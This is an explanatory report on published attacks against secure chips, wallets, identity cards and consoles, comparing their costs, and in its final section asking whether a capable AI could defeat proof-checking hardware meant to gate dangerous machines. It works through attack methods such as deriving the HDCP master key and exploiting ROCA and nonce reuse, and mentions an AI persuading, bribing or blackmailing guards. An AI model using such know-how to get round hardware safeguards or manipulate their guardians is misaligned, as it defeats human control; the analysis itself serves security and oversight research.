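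Mark Karpelès, the former head of the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, bought a tampered Ledger wallet in Malaysia and found a small circuit board hidden under its screen. The board had a microcontroller, an antenna and a mobile data chip with its own SIM. Karpelès says the implant records the recovery phrase when the wallet displays it to the new owner, then transmits it to the thief. Ledger has confirmed finding an implant in one device but has not said how it works.

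If Karpelès is right, the thieves didn't have to attack the secure element, because the implant read the seed words on their way to the screen. Even if the secure element generated and stored the seed perfectly, the wallet still had to display the words so the owner could write them down. A bus tap similarly reads a disk key on its way from a TPM to the processor.

Karpelès's wallet arrived in intact shrink wrap. It passed Ledger's Genuine Check, a form of attestation, because its security chip was genuine, but the check could not detect an extra circuit board next to the chip. A proof-checking device in a DNA synthesiser would have the same problem if someone opened the synthesiser on its way from the factory and added a circuit to control the pumps. The device could still correctly attest to its own hardware and software.

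The thieves could collect phrases for months and then empty all the wallets at once, before anyone raised the alarm. The analytics company Bitquery found that more than 80% of the drained wallets it traced had first received money in June or later.

Nobody has established where the thieves installed the implants. Joe Grand had found simpler ones in several Ledgers from unauthorised online sellers and told the company in March. After the October thefts, a customer in Germany reported finding implants in two wallets from MediaMarkt, a large electronics chain and authorised reseller. Ledger suggested that resellers might have bought stock from unofficial sources or resold returned devices. The customer disputes this because a shop employee said returned wallets go back to Ledger. If true, that would suggest tampering earlier in the supply chain, but one employee's remark is weak evidence.

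### Why the thieves left the chips alone

The average loss in the Ledger case was more than the cost of the Donjon's laser equipment, so one well-filled wallet could have paid for a laboratory. But a thief with a laser first has to steal the wallet, usually without knowing how much it controls. The owner can use the written recovery phrase to move the coins as soon as they notice the loss. A thief who succeeds still has to start again with the next wallet.

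The Coldcard thieves could take money from thousands of addresses without touching a wallet. The Ledger thieves, or their accomplices, had to open each device, but only to fit a circuit board. They could then wait for the owners to set up the wallets and put money in.

No publicly known theft using glitches or lasers was on the scale of the two in 2026. Some thieves may have used these methods without anyone finding out, since the owner of a stolen wallet often cannot tell how the thief got the key.

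The Coldcard and Ledger thieves wanted as much money as possible and did not need any particular person's key. Someone trying to defeat a proof-checking device may need one specific key and already own the machine that holds it. They would have good reason to look first for a weak random number generator or an exposed wire. If they found neither, they could still take the chip to a laboratory, and no separate owner would be trying to cancel the key before they extracted it.

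## When one break opens every device: shared keys and shared flaws

The Coldcard thieves could rob thousands of owners because the owners' wallets all had the same flaw. Security engineers call this a class break, an attack that, once found, works on every device of the same type.

If it costs *I* to work out an attack and *E* to repeat it on one more device, an attacker who breaks *N* devices pays

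*I*/*N* + *E*

for each. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a way into some chip. If every chip has its own key, the attacker has to take each one to the laboratory, at $20,000 a time. If all the chips share a key, the attacker extracts it once and copies it, so *E* is close to zero.

| Chips attacked | Cost per chip, unique keys | Cost per chip, shared key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,020,000 | $1,000,000 |
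| 100 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 million | $20,001 | $1 |

An attacker who wants only one key pays about the same whether chips have unique keys or share one. Breaking a million chips costs about $20 billion if each has its own key, but still $1 million if they all share one. Pay-TV pirates took advantage of shared keys when they opened one card and sold clones of it.

### MIFARE Classic: a secret cipher in a billion cards

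NXP's MIFARE Classic is a contactless chip used in door passes and transport tickets, including London's Oyster card. Operators could give each card its own keys, but every card used the same cipher, which NXP kept secret. By 2008 NXP had sold more than a billion of the chips.

In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, Nohl, Evans and colleagues describe how they read the cipher from the chip. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, polished away the chip's layers one at a time and photographed each through an ordinary optical microscope. The chip had several thousand logic gates but only about 70 kinds of gate. Once they had marked an example of each kind, software found the remaining gates in under ten minutes. They then looked for a register 48 bits long, the length of the key, and traced the wires around it, mostly by hand.

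The cipher was weak. It used about 400 gates, compared with 3,400 for the smallest known AES circuit, and an array of 64 programmable chips could try every key in under 50 minutes. The card's "random" numbers depended only on how long it had been switched on, so an attacker could control them through timing. Looking up a key in tables calculated in advance would then take minutes. The same tables would work for cards with different identity numbers, so an attacker would need to calculate them only once.

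Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands published further attacks in 2008. According to the university's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, NXP asked a court to stop publication and lost.

No public total exists for what operators spent on replacing the cards. Nohl and colleagues put the price at €0.50 per chip in small quantities, and at least twice that for chips with established ciphers. At those prices, a billion better chips would have cost at least €1 billion, excluding readers. Operators buying in bulk would have paid less, and many of the old cards had probably gone out of use.

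### HDCP: forty keys that reveal the master

HDCP encrypts video sent from a player or computer to a screen. A central authority calculates each device's private key from the device's public key and a master secret. Two devices exchange public keys, and each combines the other's public key with its own private key to get the same shared number.

In a small version that shows the weakness, the master secret is two rows of numbers, (3, 5) and (5, 2). A device with public key (*x*, *y*) gets *x* times the top row plus *y* times the bottom row as its private key. Device A, with public key (1, 1), gets (8, 7), and device B, with (1, 2), gets (13, 9). To agree on a number, A uses B's public key to compute 8 × 1 + 7 × 2 = 22, and B uses A's to compute 13 × 1 + 9 × 1 = 22.

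Someone who opens both devices can subtract A's keys from B's. The public keys differ by (0, 1), so the difference between the private keys, (5, 2), is the bottom row of the master secret. Subtracting that row from A's private key gives the top row, (3, 5). The attacker can now make keys for devices that never existed. A false device with public key (3, 1) gets the private key (14, 17), and when it connects to A, both compute 31.

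Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues explained in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001) that an attacker needs the keys of at least forty devices, because the real master secret has forty rows of forty numbers. Some sets of forty don't work because their public keys overlap too much, but in their tests 50 random devices almost always included a suitable set. An attacker might not need to open any devices, since a licensed manufacturer could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000. HDCP's designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 gates and avoided standard public-key cryptography to keep it cheap.

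The HDCP master key appeared online in 2010. In the Chaos Computer Club's *The master key* (2024), the people responsible say they derived it from public sources and cheap hardware. TechSpot reports that Intel confirmed the key was genuine, but expected several hundred licensees to keep using HDCP and pointed to laws against circumvention devices. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* predicted little effect on consumers for much the same reason. Consumers did not have to replace their televisions, but a regulator could not keep relying on proof-checking devices whose master key was public.

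### ROCA: a shortcut in a certified library

In 2017 researchers found a flaw, which they named ROCA, that made Infineon's certified library generate weak RSA keys. Every chip had its own key, but an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without touching the chip. The same library later turned out to contain the flaw behind EUCLEAK.

The usual way to find a prime for an RSA key is to pick random numbers and test them until one is prime, which is slow on a smart card. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out that Infineon's library instead built its primes in the form

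*p* = *kM* + (65537*ᵃ* mod *M*).

For a 2048-bit key, *M* is the product of the first 126 primes, and only *k* and *a* vary. No number of this form is divisible by any of those 126 primes, so the chip spends less time testing numbers that are obviously not prime. But *M* is almost as long as *p*, so *k* must be short, and the powers of 65537 produce only a small fraction of the possible remainders. Dividing them by 37, for instance, leaves a remainder of only 1, 10 or 26, while a normal large prime could leave any of 36 remainders. The public key's remainders follow the same pattern, so a laptop can recognise a vulnerable key in microseconds.

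To find *p*, the attacker guesses its remainder modulo *M* and uses Don Coppersmith's method, which can calculate the rest of a prime from about half of its bits. The remainder provides far more than half, so Nemec and colleagues replaced *M* with a smaller divisor of *M* that leaves fewer remainders to guess. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, this reduced the search to about 2³⁴ guesses. Nemec and colleagues estimate that breaking a 2048-bit key would cost at most $40,305 on rented computers, or $944 in electricity for someone with their own. The average cost would be half as much.

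Finding the flaw required no laboratory. The discoverers' page, CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), says they studied large numbers of keys exported from cards, without reverse-engineering the chip or the library. They announced the flaw two weeks before publishing the method. In *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017), Bernstein and Lange describe working out the main ideas from the announcement within a day and writing a faster attack within a week. A hint can therefore remove most of the work of identifying a flaw.

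Nemec and colleagues also criticise the certification process for rewarding secrecy. In the Common Criteria table given earlier, an attack scores more points if it requires confidential design documents, so a secret design makes a chip look stronger. Here, secrecy may have kept outside mathematicians from noticing the shortcut years earlier.

Nemec and colleagues put the number of affected devices at tens of millions or more, while the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) gives a figure of at least 1 billion chips.

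### Renewing Estonia's identity cards

About 800,000 Estonian identity cards had the flaw, in a country of 1.3 million people who use the cards to sign contracts and vote online. Postimees' *Criminals could have theoretically made digital clones* puts the cost of breaking one card at €80,000 and of breaking them all at €60 billion. Bernstein and Lange put the cost thousands of times lower. The electricity to break one card costs $472 on average, which is already well over a hundred times less than the Postimees figure. At that price, breaking about 760,000 cards would cost some $360 million. Because each card had its own key, mass forgery was still expensive, but unique keys did little to protect a minister or a company director whose signature was worth more than $472.

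The police suspended 760,000 certificates on 3 November 2017. Owners could renew their cards from a home computer with a card reader, or at a police service point. Renewal worked because the cards also contained other cryptographic libraries. By 8 December owners had renewed about 327,000, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). No card was known to have been misused.

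Postimees' *Cyber-lollygagging cost the state millions* puts the cost at at least €4 million in direct expenses and at least as much again in working hours, or about €10 per card. The Information System Authority's share was €1,115,616, according to ERR News' *ID card crisis cost Information System Authority €1 million*. Countries that could not update their cards remotely had a harder time.

### Two game consoles

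A console maker signs its games and system software, and every console of that type accepts the signature. Sony reused the same nonce in its ECDSA signatures for the PlayStation 3, which revealed its private keys. One of the people who derived the HDCP master key also found this mistake, and a team of hackers presented it in 2010.

In the small ECDSA example used earlier, *n* was 19, the nonce was 8, and a message with hash 4 gave *s* = 11. If the signer uses the same nonce for a message with hash 6, *s* is 16. An attacker can see that *r* is the same in both signatures, and calculates

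*k* = (6 − 4)/(16 − 11) = 2/5 = 8 mod 19,

because 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 19. The nonce then gives the private key, as before. No amount of tamper resistance in the console could have prevented this, since the signing keys were never in it. Anyone who had them could sign software that the consoles would accept as Sony's own.

Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in 2013, lasted much longer. In the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) described how Microsoft had designed the console to resist tampering by its owners, after people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke it with two voltage glitches.

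Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that Gaasedelen attacked the boot ROM, the unchangeable program that runs first. It has only about 19 kilobytes of code, adds random delays and offers no debugging port. The attack uses two glitches. The first stops the chip from turning on its memory protection, and the second disrupts a copying routine so that the processor jumps to instructions the attacker has supplied. Each works about once in 100 attempts, so both work about once in 10,000. If an attempt took one second, breaking into a console would take under three hours on average, but Gaasedelen needed millions of runs to find the right timing.

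The attack decrypts all the console's system software, which an attacker has to do only once. To run unauthorised software on another console, an attacker still has to open and glitch it. Microsoft cannot patch the boot ROM, so only new hardware would remove the flaw. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived, Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) reports that the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not the later One S or One X.

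The console resisted attack for so long partly because most of its software could be replaced. According to Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the keys changed between versions, so someone who broke one version could not decrypt the next. The boot ROM was the exception, and Gaasedelen got in there. The console also lasted twelve years because few people had a reason to try to break it. Kotaku cites the argument that an official developer mode, which had let owners run their own apps since 2016, removed a common motive for breaking in. Voltage glitching was already well known in 2013, so a determined team might have succeeded years earlier. A proof-checking device that kept a state from something it badly wanted would attract more effort.

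### Unique keys and revocation

The obvious remedy for a shared key is to give each device its own. The factory then has to generate, certify and keep track of millions of keys. It is safer to generate them inside the chips so that no copies exist, because a thief who copies a factory's key records gets every key. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* reports that Estonia's card maker broke its contract by generating the keys of more than 74,000 cards outside the chip. The police demanded €152 million over this, in a dispute separate from the one over ROCA.

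Unique keys help much less with attestation, where one broken device is usually enough. In the example at the start of this section, breaking one device costs $1,020,000. If the attacker uses its key to vouch for a million false devices, the cost is $1.02 per false device, only two cents more than with a shared key. ROCA made this possible without opening a chip. Nemec and colleagues note that an attacker who factorises a TPM's built-in key can use it to certify keys created outside the TPM, and remote systems will trust them.

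Verifiers can end this by revoking the key, which means they stop accepting it, but only after somebody notices. They could compare records and look for one key in two places at once. That requires them to stay connected and to identify individual devices, which reduces privacy somewhat, and it fails if the attacker switches off the real device and runs only one fake. Even a known flaw can take a long time to act on. The researchers told Infineon about ROCA on 1 February 2017, nine months before Estonia suspended its certificates.

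HDCP also had a revocation list, but someone with the master key can create new keys that are not on it, or build a device that repeats back the public key of whatever it is connected to. Crosby and colleagues point out that such a device cannot be blocked. They also mention that HDCP's licence allowed revocation at the request of the US National Security Agency. Whoever controls a proof-checking system's revocation list could likewise shut down any machine that depends on that system.

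### Updates and second suppliers

Estonia avoided replacing its cards because their code could be updated, and Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* says the country's newest cards are also designed to be upgraded. But updates reach people slowly. Five weeks after the suspension, more than half of the affected cards had still not been updated. An update channel also adds another shared key, the maker's signing key, and anyone who obtains it can install software on every device.

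Buying from several suppliers limits how many devices one flaw can affect, but testing and maintaining more than one design costs more, and the suppliers may be less independent than they look. ROCA affected TPMs in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu, so a company that had bought from all four could still have had the same Infineon flaw throughout. Using two designs can even help an attacker if the regulator accepts approval from either one, because the attacker can choose the weaker design. Requiring approval from both for every action adds protection, but then a fault in either design stops the machine.

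### Splitting the signing key

Threshold signing divides a key among several devices, so that a certain number of them have to cooperate to sign anything. In the small RSA example used earlier, the private exponent was 107 and the signature of 2 was 161. The owner can split 107 into 50 and 57 and give one part to each of two devices. One computes 2⁵⁰, which is 89 modulo 187, and the other computes 2⁵⁷, which is 172. Multiplying the results gives

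89 × 172 = 15,308 = 161 mod 187.

This is the same signature, and neither device ever had the whole key. More elaborate schemes let any three of five devices sign, so two can fail without stopping the system. The owner pays for five devices and the communication between them. Each device also has to check the proof itself, because if four rely on the fifth's check, an attacker only has to get a false proof past that one.

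Threshold signing adds little protection if all the devices are the same model. With the invented chip, breaking one device costs $1.02 million, and breaking three identical ones costs $1.06 million, because the attacker pays the $1 million identification cost once and then $20,000 per device. If the three have unrelated designs that are equally hard to break, the attacker pays the identification cost three times, and the total rises to $3.06 million. An AI company that keeps all five devices in its own building can also work on them undisturbed, whereas if other organisations hold three, it has to get hold of at least one that somebody else is guarding.

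## What the attacks cost, compared

The $1 million break in that example was invented. The table gives the published costs of 17 real attacks.

| Device | Certification | Method | Equipment | Time to find | Time to repeat | Access | Devices destroyed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS5002FP (1990s) | Unknown | Guessed instructions | About $300 and a PC | Under 3 months | Unknown | In hand | None | Secrecy |
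| IBM 4758 (2000–02) | FIPS 140-1 Level 4 | Permitted commands | $995 | Unknown | 20 minutes, then 2 days | Insider's login | None | Secrecy |
| Infineon TPM (2010) | Probably Common Criteria | Ion beam, needles | $350 an hour | 6–9 months | 6–7 hours | Laboratory | Many | Secrecy |
| Estonian identity card (2017) | Common Criteria | Factoring a weak key | $472 in electricity, or about $20,000 rented | Unknown | Unknown | None | None | Secrecy |
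| STMicroelectronics TPM (2019) | Common Criteria | Timing | A computer | Unknown | 80 minutes | Operating system | None | Secrecy |
| Trezor wallets (2020) | Unknown | Voltage glitch | Several hundred dollars | Unknown | 15 minutes | In hand | Unknown | Integrity, then secrecy |
| Laptop with separate TPM (2019–24) | TPM usually certified | Bus tap | From under $10 | Unknown | 43 seconds to several hours | Laptop opened | None | Secrecy |
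| AMD firmware TPM (2023) | Unknown | Voltage glitch | About $195 | Unknown | 2–3 hours | Laptop opened | Unknown | Integrity, then secrecy |
| YubiKey 5 (2024) | AVA_VAN.5 | Emissions | €10,000–40,000 | 2 years | About 25 hours | Case opened | None | Secrecy |
| RP2350, Cullen (2024) | PSA Level 2 sought | Supply glitch | Well under $1,000 | Under 5 months | Unknown | In hand | Unknown | Integrity, then secrecy |
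| RP2350, IOActive (2025) | PSA Level 2 sought | Ion beam imaging | $400–600 an hour | 1–2 weeks (estimate) | 1–2 days | Laboratory | Every target | Secrecy |
| Intel and AMD servers, TEE.fail (2025) | Unknown | Interposer | Under $1,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Server opened, operating system | None | Secrecy |
| Intel and AMD servers, DDRop (2026) | Unknown | Interposer | $159 | Unknown | One brief visit | Server opened, hypervisor | None | Integrity, then secrecy |
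| AMD servers, Fabricked (2026) | Unknown | Altered BIOS | None | Unknown | Unknown | Hypervisor, BIOS | None | Integrity, then secrecy |
| RP2350 A4 (2026) | Unknown | Light imaging, laser | About $250,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Laboratory | Unknown | Integrity, then secrecy |
| Xbox One (2026) | Unknown | Two voltage glitches | Unknown | Unknown | Under 3 hours (estimate) | Console opened | Unknown | Integrity, then secrecy |
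| Coldcard Mk3 (2026) | Unknown | Guessing seeds | Unknown | Unknown | Under a second to 13 days | None | None | Secrecy |

("None" under devices destroyed means that the method doesn't require it. Researchers may still have ruined some while practising.)

### Which cost dominates?

Researchers usually publish the price of their parts, but there is no public figure for how long 12 of these 17 attacks took to find. This is a serious gap, because people's time was probably the largest cost. Roche describes EUCLEAK, the attack on the YubiKey, as a two-year journey. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, and Roche spent only a quarter of those two years on the attack, the work would have cost $150,000, more than three times the price of the equipment.

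The official points system spreads the difficulty more evenly. In an example from Thiebeauld (2015), an attacker extracts an AES key from a secure element by statistical analysis. Expertise and equipment contribute 7 points each, and time and knowledge of the design contribute 6 each, for a total of 26. The total falls to 20 if the attacker doesn't need closely guarded design documents, which account for the 6 knowledge points.

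Real attackers often found cheap substitutes for such documents. Roche learned how Infineon's code worked from an openly sold smart card, and Cullen studied datasheets and patents. Secrecy probably delayed Roche, but a funded organisation could also recruit someone who had worked on the design.

Access is the main obstacle for a thief, but the owner of a device already has it. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a separate guide for larger devices, counts the window of opportunity as a distinct factor. That factor would not limit an operator attacking its own proof-checking device. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace, so outsiders who get brief access may go unnoticed.

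### How often attackers went around the chip

In eight of the 17 cases, the attackers read or altered data outside the protected chip, used commands or settings that it accepted, or calculated the key from public information. They did not open the chip, inject a fault into it or measure a side channel. Where the price is known, their equipment cost about $1,000 or less, apart from the rented computers for the Estonian cards. The attacks on the chips themselves cost from almost nothing to $250,000.

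All 17 attacks exposed secrets, and seven did so by first making the device misbehave. Researchers usually look for keys because an extracted key is convincing proof of success, so the table is weak evidence of how hard it is to break integrity alone. An attacker can sometimes use the same weakness to read secrets and to break integrity. According to Keysight (2025), the Battering RAM team replayed encrypted data to read an enclave's secrets, and replayed an encrypted measurement to make AMD's security processor attest to a virtual machine with a back door.

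### Have prices fallen?

The cost of tapping memory has fallen the most, from an estimated $170,000 in 2020 to under $1,000 in 2025, though much of the earlier cost may have been avoidable. Lasers have also become cheaper, at least for inducing simple faults. Keysight describes Courdesses's home-built system as one of several new low-cost designs.

The cost of ion beam work has fallen more slowly. Renting a machine cost a few hundred dollars an hour in 1999 and costs about the same now, so after inflation the price has roughly halved.

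Certification rules have changed with the equipment market. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) classed every ion beam machine and scanning electron microscope as bespoke. ENISA's 2025 guide moved low-end models to a lower category, specialised. An attack that needs only a low-end machine therefore scores 7 points for equipment instead of 11, so a chip that scored 31 under the old rules could now score 27 and fail. ENISA also stops counting the time and expertise needed to develop a technique once certification bodies consider that technique established.

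These price falls mostly concern older or exposed parts. For the newest chips, there are too few public attacks to show a trend.

### Did certification predict the cost?

Certification gave some indication of how hard a chip was to attack directly. On ENISA's scale, Cullen's attack on the uncertified RP2350 scored roughly 21, EUCLEAK 25 and Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon TPM about 29. These scores depend on several assumptions, and three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Certification was a poor guide to the cheapest attack. The 4758 had the highest physical rating, but two researchers got its keys with a $995 circuit board and an employee's permissions.

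Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and used software to match the products to a public database of vulnerabilities. The software found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them. In a sample the researchers checked, 89% of the product matches were correct.

Products with higher AVA_VAN grades had almost as many known flaws as those with lower grades, but the flaws were somewhat milder. The grade's rank correlation was −0.08 with the number of flaws and −0.34 with their average severity, where −1 would mean that a higher grade always went with fewer or milder flaws, and 0 that there was no relationship.

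This is weak evidence about secure elements. Janovsky and colleagues had to leave smart cards out of the comparison because the database contained only two distinct flaws in that category, ROCA and the one in Google's Titan key. They explain that the smart-card industry doesn't mainly report vulnerabilities through the database. Severity scores also measure the damage a flaw could do more than the cost of finding it.

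A high grade can also make a chip more attractive to attack. Matyas (2024), presenting later work by the same group, reports that the chips most often built into other certified products tend to have higher grades. The ten most reused products are in 16% of all active certified smart cards. A cryptographic flaw in one of these widely used chips would spread to about 70% of the products that depend on it.

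The thresholds for smart cards have not changed, but laboratories now apply them to other products. O’Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, warns that the method concentrates on physical attacks and does not really cover attacks with several parts. One attack on Qualcomm's phone TEE combined four flaws, each worth 6 to 8 points to find. ENISA counts expertise and equipment once for the whole attack, so finding the complete chain would score only 11 if an expert with standard equipment needed two months in all.

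### What the record leaves out

Researchers rarely publish failures. Roche first searched another part of the signature calculation without success, then gave up for several months after finding the leak. If Roche had not returned to it, the leak might still be unknown. Nobody knows how many people tried to break the RP2350 and never submitted an entry.

Published costs leave out failed attempts, which makes attacks look cheaper than they are. If ten teams each spend $100,000 attacking similar chips and only one succeeds, the published cost is $100,000, but the teams spent $1 million in total. Researchers also choose targets they expect to break or can study easily, as the Fabricked team did when it turned from Intel to AMD.

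Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it hides cheaper or better attacks. ENISA publishes only outlines of the attacks that laboratories must consider, and the detailed examples stay with certification bodies. Makers rarely publish what their own tests found, and intelligence services have even less reason to disclose their findings.

### What states and companies can do

Anderson and Kuhn give some early evidence of what goes unpublished. By 1996 there were several hundred professionally equipped semiconductor laboratories worldwide. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, had developed an infrared laser method for reading the state of individual transistors through the back of a chip. The method had only recently been declassified, 17 years before Helfmeier and Nedospasov published their attacks through the back of the chip.

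Anderson and Kuhn also heard from a source they considered reliable that an American chipmaker had reverse-engineered the Clipper chip soon after its launch. The US government had designed Clipper to hide a secret cipher, with defences that included links set after manufacture and oscillators that interfered with electromagnetic measurements. The claim is second-hand, but it suggests that a commercial laboratory could defeat protection designed for a government.

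Leaked documents show that states have continued this work. In 2015 The Intercept published papers from a CIA-sponsored conference. Researchers had described extracting BitLocker keys from TPMs in 2010, nine years before Pulse Security published its cheap bus tap. Others were trying to extract keys from Apple's processors by measuring power use and by taking the chips apart. The documents don't show whether those attempts succeeded.

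States also try to get keys without attacking the chip. Other documents published by The Intercept describe how British and American intelligence targeted Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, to steal keys as they were sent to mobile operators. Gemalto said that an operation had probably taken place but denied that it had led to a massive theft of keys.

The best-known price is for breaking into a phone without a secure enclave. Senator Dianne Feinstein said in 2017 that the FBI had paid $900,000 to get into an iPhone 5c used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. In 2016 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge showed that about $100 of equipment could get around that model's limit on PIN guesses by repeatedly restoring an old copy of its memory. The FBI was paying for speed and reliability as well as the method, so prices paid by governments may be far above the cost of the parts.

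Documents leaked in 2024 showed that Cellebrite, one of the largest firms that unlock phones for the police, could not then unlock iPhones running the newest versions of Apple's software. A state laboratory willing to ruin a hundred practice chips for one key has more options than Cellebrite, which sells a product that police staff can use repeatedly without destroying evidence.

Bounties are another rough guide to what attacks cost. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward for attacks that require physical access to a locked device to $500,000, compared with $2 million for the most serious remote attacks. The attacks may cost more or less than that to develop. Raspberry Pi got four working attacks for $20,000 each, partly because some people wanted the challenge or the publicity.

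### A price for one key

Suppose a funded organisation wants one key from one certified secure element. The chip has 40-nanometre features, which Roche says is now the most common size for smart cards. The organisation can work on it undisturbed for up to two years and buy identical chips for practice. The key never changes, no flaw is publicly known, and there is no easier way to get the key than by attacking the chip. As before, a specialist costs $300,000 a year.

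| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1 person-year, $0.3 million | 6 person-years, $1.8 million | 20 person-years, $6 million |
| Equipment and samples | Mostly rented, $0.1 million | Partly bought, $0.5 million | Own laboratory, $4 million |
| Total | $0.4 million | $2.3 million | $10 million |

The low estimate is about twice the commercial price reported for Tarnovsky's reverse engineering in 2010. The high estimate allows for a large team that tries several approaches that fail and needs its own machines. The labour figures are guesses based on a handful of cases, so the true cost could easily fall outside the range. Even $10 million would be a small expense for a major intelligence service.

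If the device had an exposed wire or a carelessly designed command, one specialist might break it in a few months with $1,000 of parts, for a total of about $100,000 including labor. Repeating the attack on another device of the same model would cost much less, as it did for Tarnovsky.

Even a well-funded organisation risks destroying the only copy of the key. If a method works on 80% of practice chips, the organisation has a one-in-five chance of ruining the target chip. It can reduce that risk by practising longer or by choosing a method that leaves the chip intact, such as recording its emissions.

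The range does not cover a sealed module like the 4758, because there is no published physical break from which to estimate the cost.

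## Could a highly capable AI defeat proof-checking hardware?

Specialists' time makes up 60 to 78% of those three estimates, so an AI that could do some of that work would make the attack cheaper. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to overtake the best human hackers eventually. They want devices that are provably impossible to break, so that the devices would stay secure even against such an AI.

### How a proof could make intelligence irrelevant

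Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if no proof exists that a device is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a capable enough AI may find it. A proof of safety rules out every such method, including those nobody has thought of.

Suppose the checker in a DNA synthesiser stores its result as one bit, and the pumps run only if that bit is 1. If only the checker's program can change the bit, a designer can prove that the pumps never run without a valid proof. The theorem is false if an attacker can also flip the bit. The designer can repair it by storing three copies and running the pumps only if all three are 1. The theorem then holds against an attacker who can flip at most two bits, however cleverly they choose them, but not against one who can flip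 three.

A proof of this kind covers a class of attackers defined by what they can physically do, and greater intelligence gives an attacker no advantage within that class. But the designer has to describe the class correctly. Cullen's single power cut replaced all eight copies of the RP2350's security flags, and a proof that treated each flipped bit as a separate fault would not have covered that attack.

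### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not physical objects. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proofs guaranteed nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. By those figures, flawless software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

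Dickson also writes that physics has no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. In the comments, Omohundro replied that the known laws describe everything in ordinary experience, up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Another commenter answered that engineers use different approximations for each material and choose them by experiment. Nobody has worked out how water freezes from fundamental physics alone.

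Omohundro seems right about the laws, but none of the attacks on chips described so far needed unknown physics. The ions in a typical focused ion beam, for example, carry about 30,000 electronvolts, some three million times less than the limit. The attacks worked because designers had left known physics out of their models or underestimated it.

Omohundro's example is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Engineers describe a chip in layers, with digital logic above electrical behaviour, and Rowhammer uses operations in the upper layer to disturb the lower one. Omohundro proposes building a formal electrical model of the effect and using AI to rewrite programs so that they provably never read memory in the harmful patterns. This could work for Rowhammer, but only because the attack was already known.

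Omohundro also pointed out that engineers' design rules produce bridges that stand for centuries, and that an AI could prove that a design follows those rules. A critic replied that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. Omohundro agreed that today's rules would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said that designers would have to include such adversaries in their models.

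### What the device would have to prove

Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

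Omohundro replied that instead of predicting harm, the synthesiser could demand a digital signature from a government database of safe sequences or from a committee that oversees new research. The proof would then only have to show that the machine never runs without a signature. That is much easier to prove, but it moves the risk to whoever signs. An attacker who steals the committee's key, or deceives its members, can get any sequence approved. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard dangerous facilities.

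Another commenter pointed out that chip companies formally verify only small parts of their designs. One proof that a circuit divides numbers correctly took 7.5 hours of computing, and engineers still rely on simulation to test larger designs. Omohundro answered that current tools search by brute force, and that an AI could instead formalise the reasoning engineers already use.

Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but expects it to help much less with modelling the world and specifying what to prove. So far this looks right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, but the point is sound because a checked proof holds only for the model it uses.

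### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson asks how anyone, even with a perfect proof, could know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Somebody may have added a back door, or the factory may have made a mistake. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. The chip's intended logic could pass every formal check because the capacitor is not part of that logic.

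Omohundro proposes keeping trustworthy records of every component from the factory onwards and designing hardware that is easier to inspect. The tampered Ledger wallet that passed its attestation check shows how hard this is. Inspectors usually compare a chip with its design by stripping off its layers, which destroys the chip, so they can check only samples.

Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would need intensive and continuous physical inspection, so the proof cannot replace the inspectors. That is a serious burden, though perhaps not a prohibitive one, since governments already accept inspections under arms treaties.

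### Thinking and doing

Attacking a chip involves analysis, such as working out the design, interpreting traces and looking for flaws. It also involves the physical work of getting hold of the device, preparing samples and running equipment. The proportion of analysis to physical work varies widely between attacks.

| Attack | Thinking | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| Coldcard seeds | Finding a flaw in public code, searching for seeds | None |
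| EUCLEAK | Working out Infineon's code; about 24 hours of analysis | Opening the case; 5 minutes of recording |
| DDRop | Research by nine people | $159 in parts; one brief visit |
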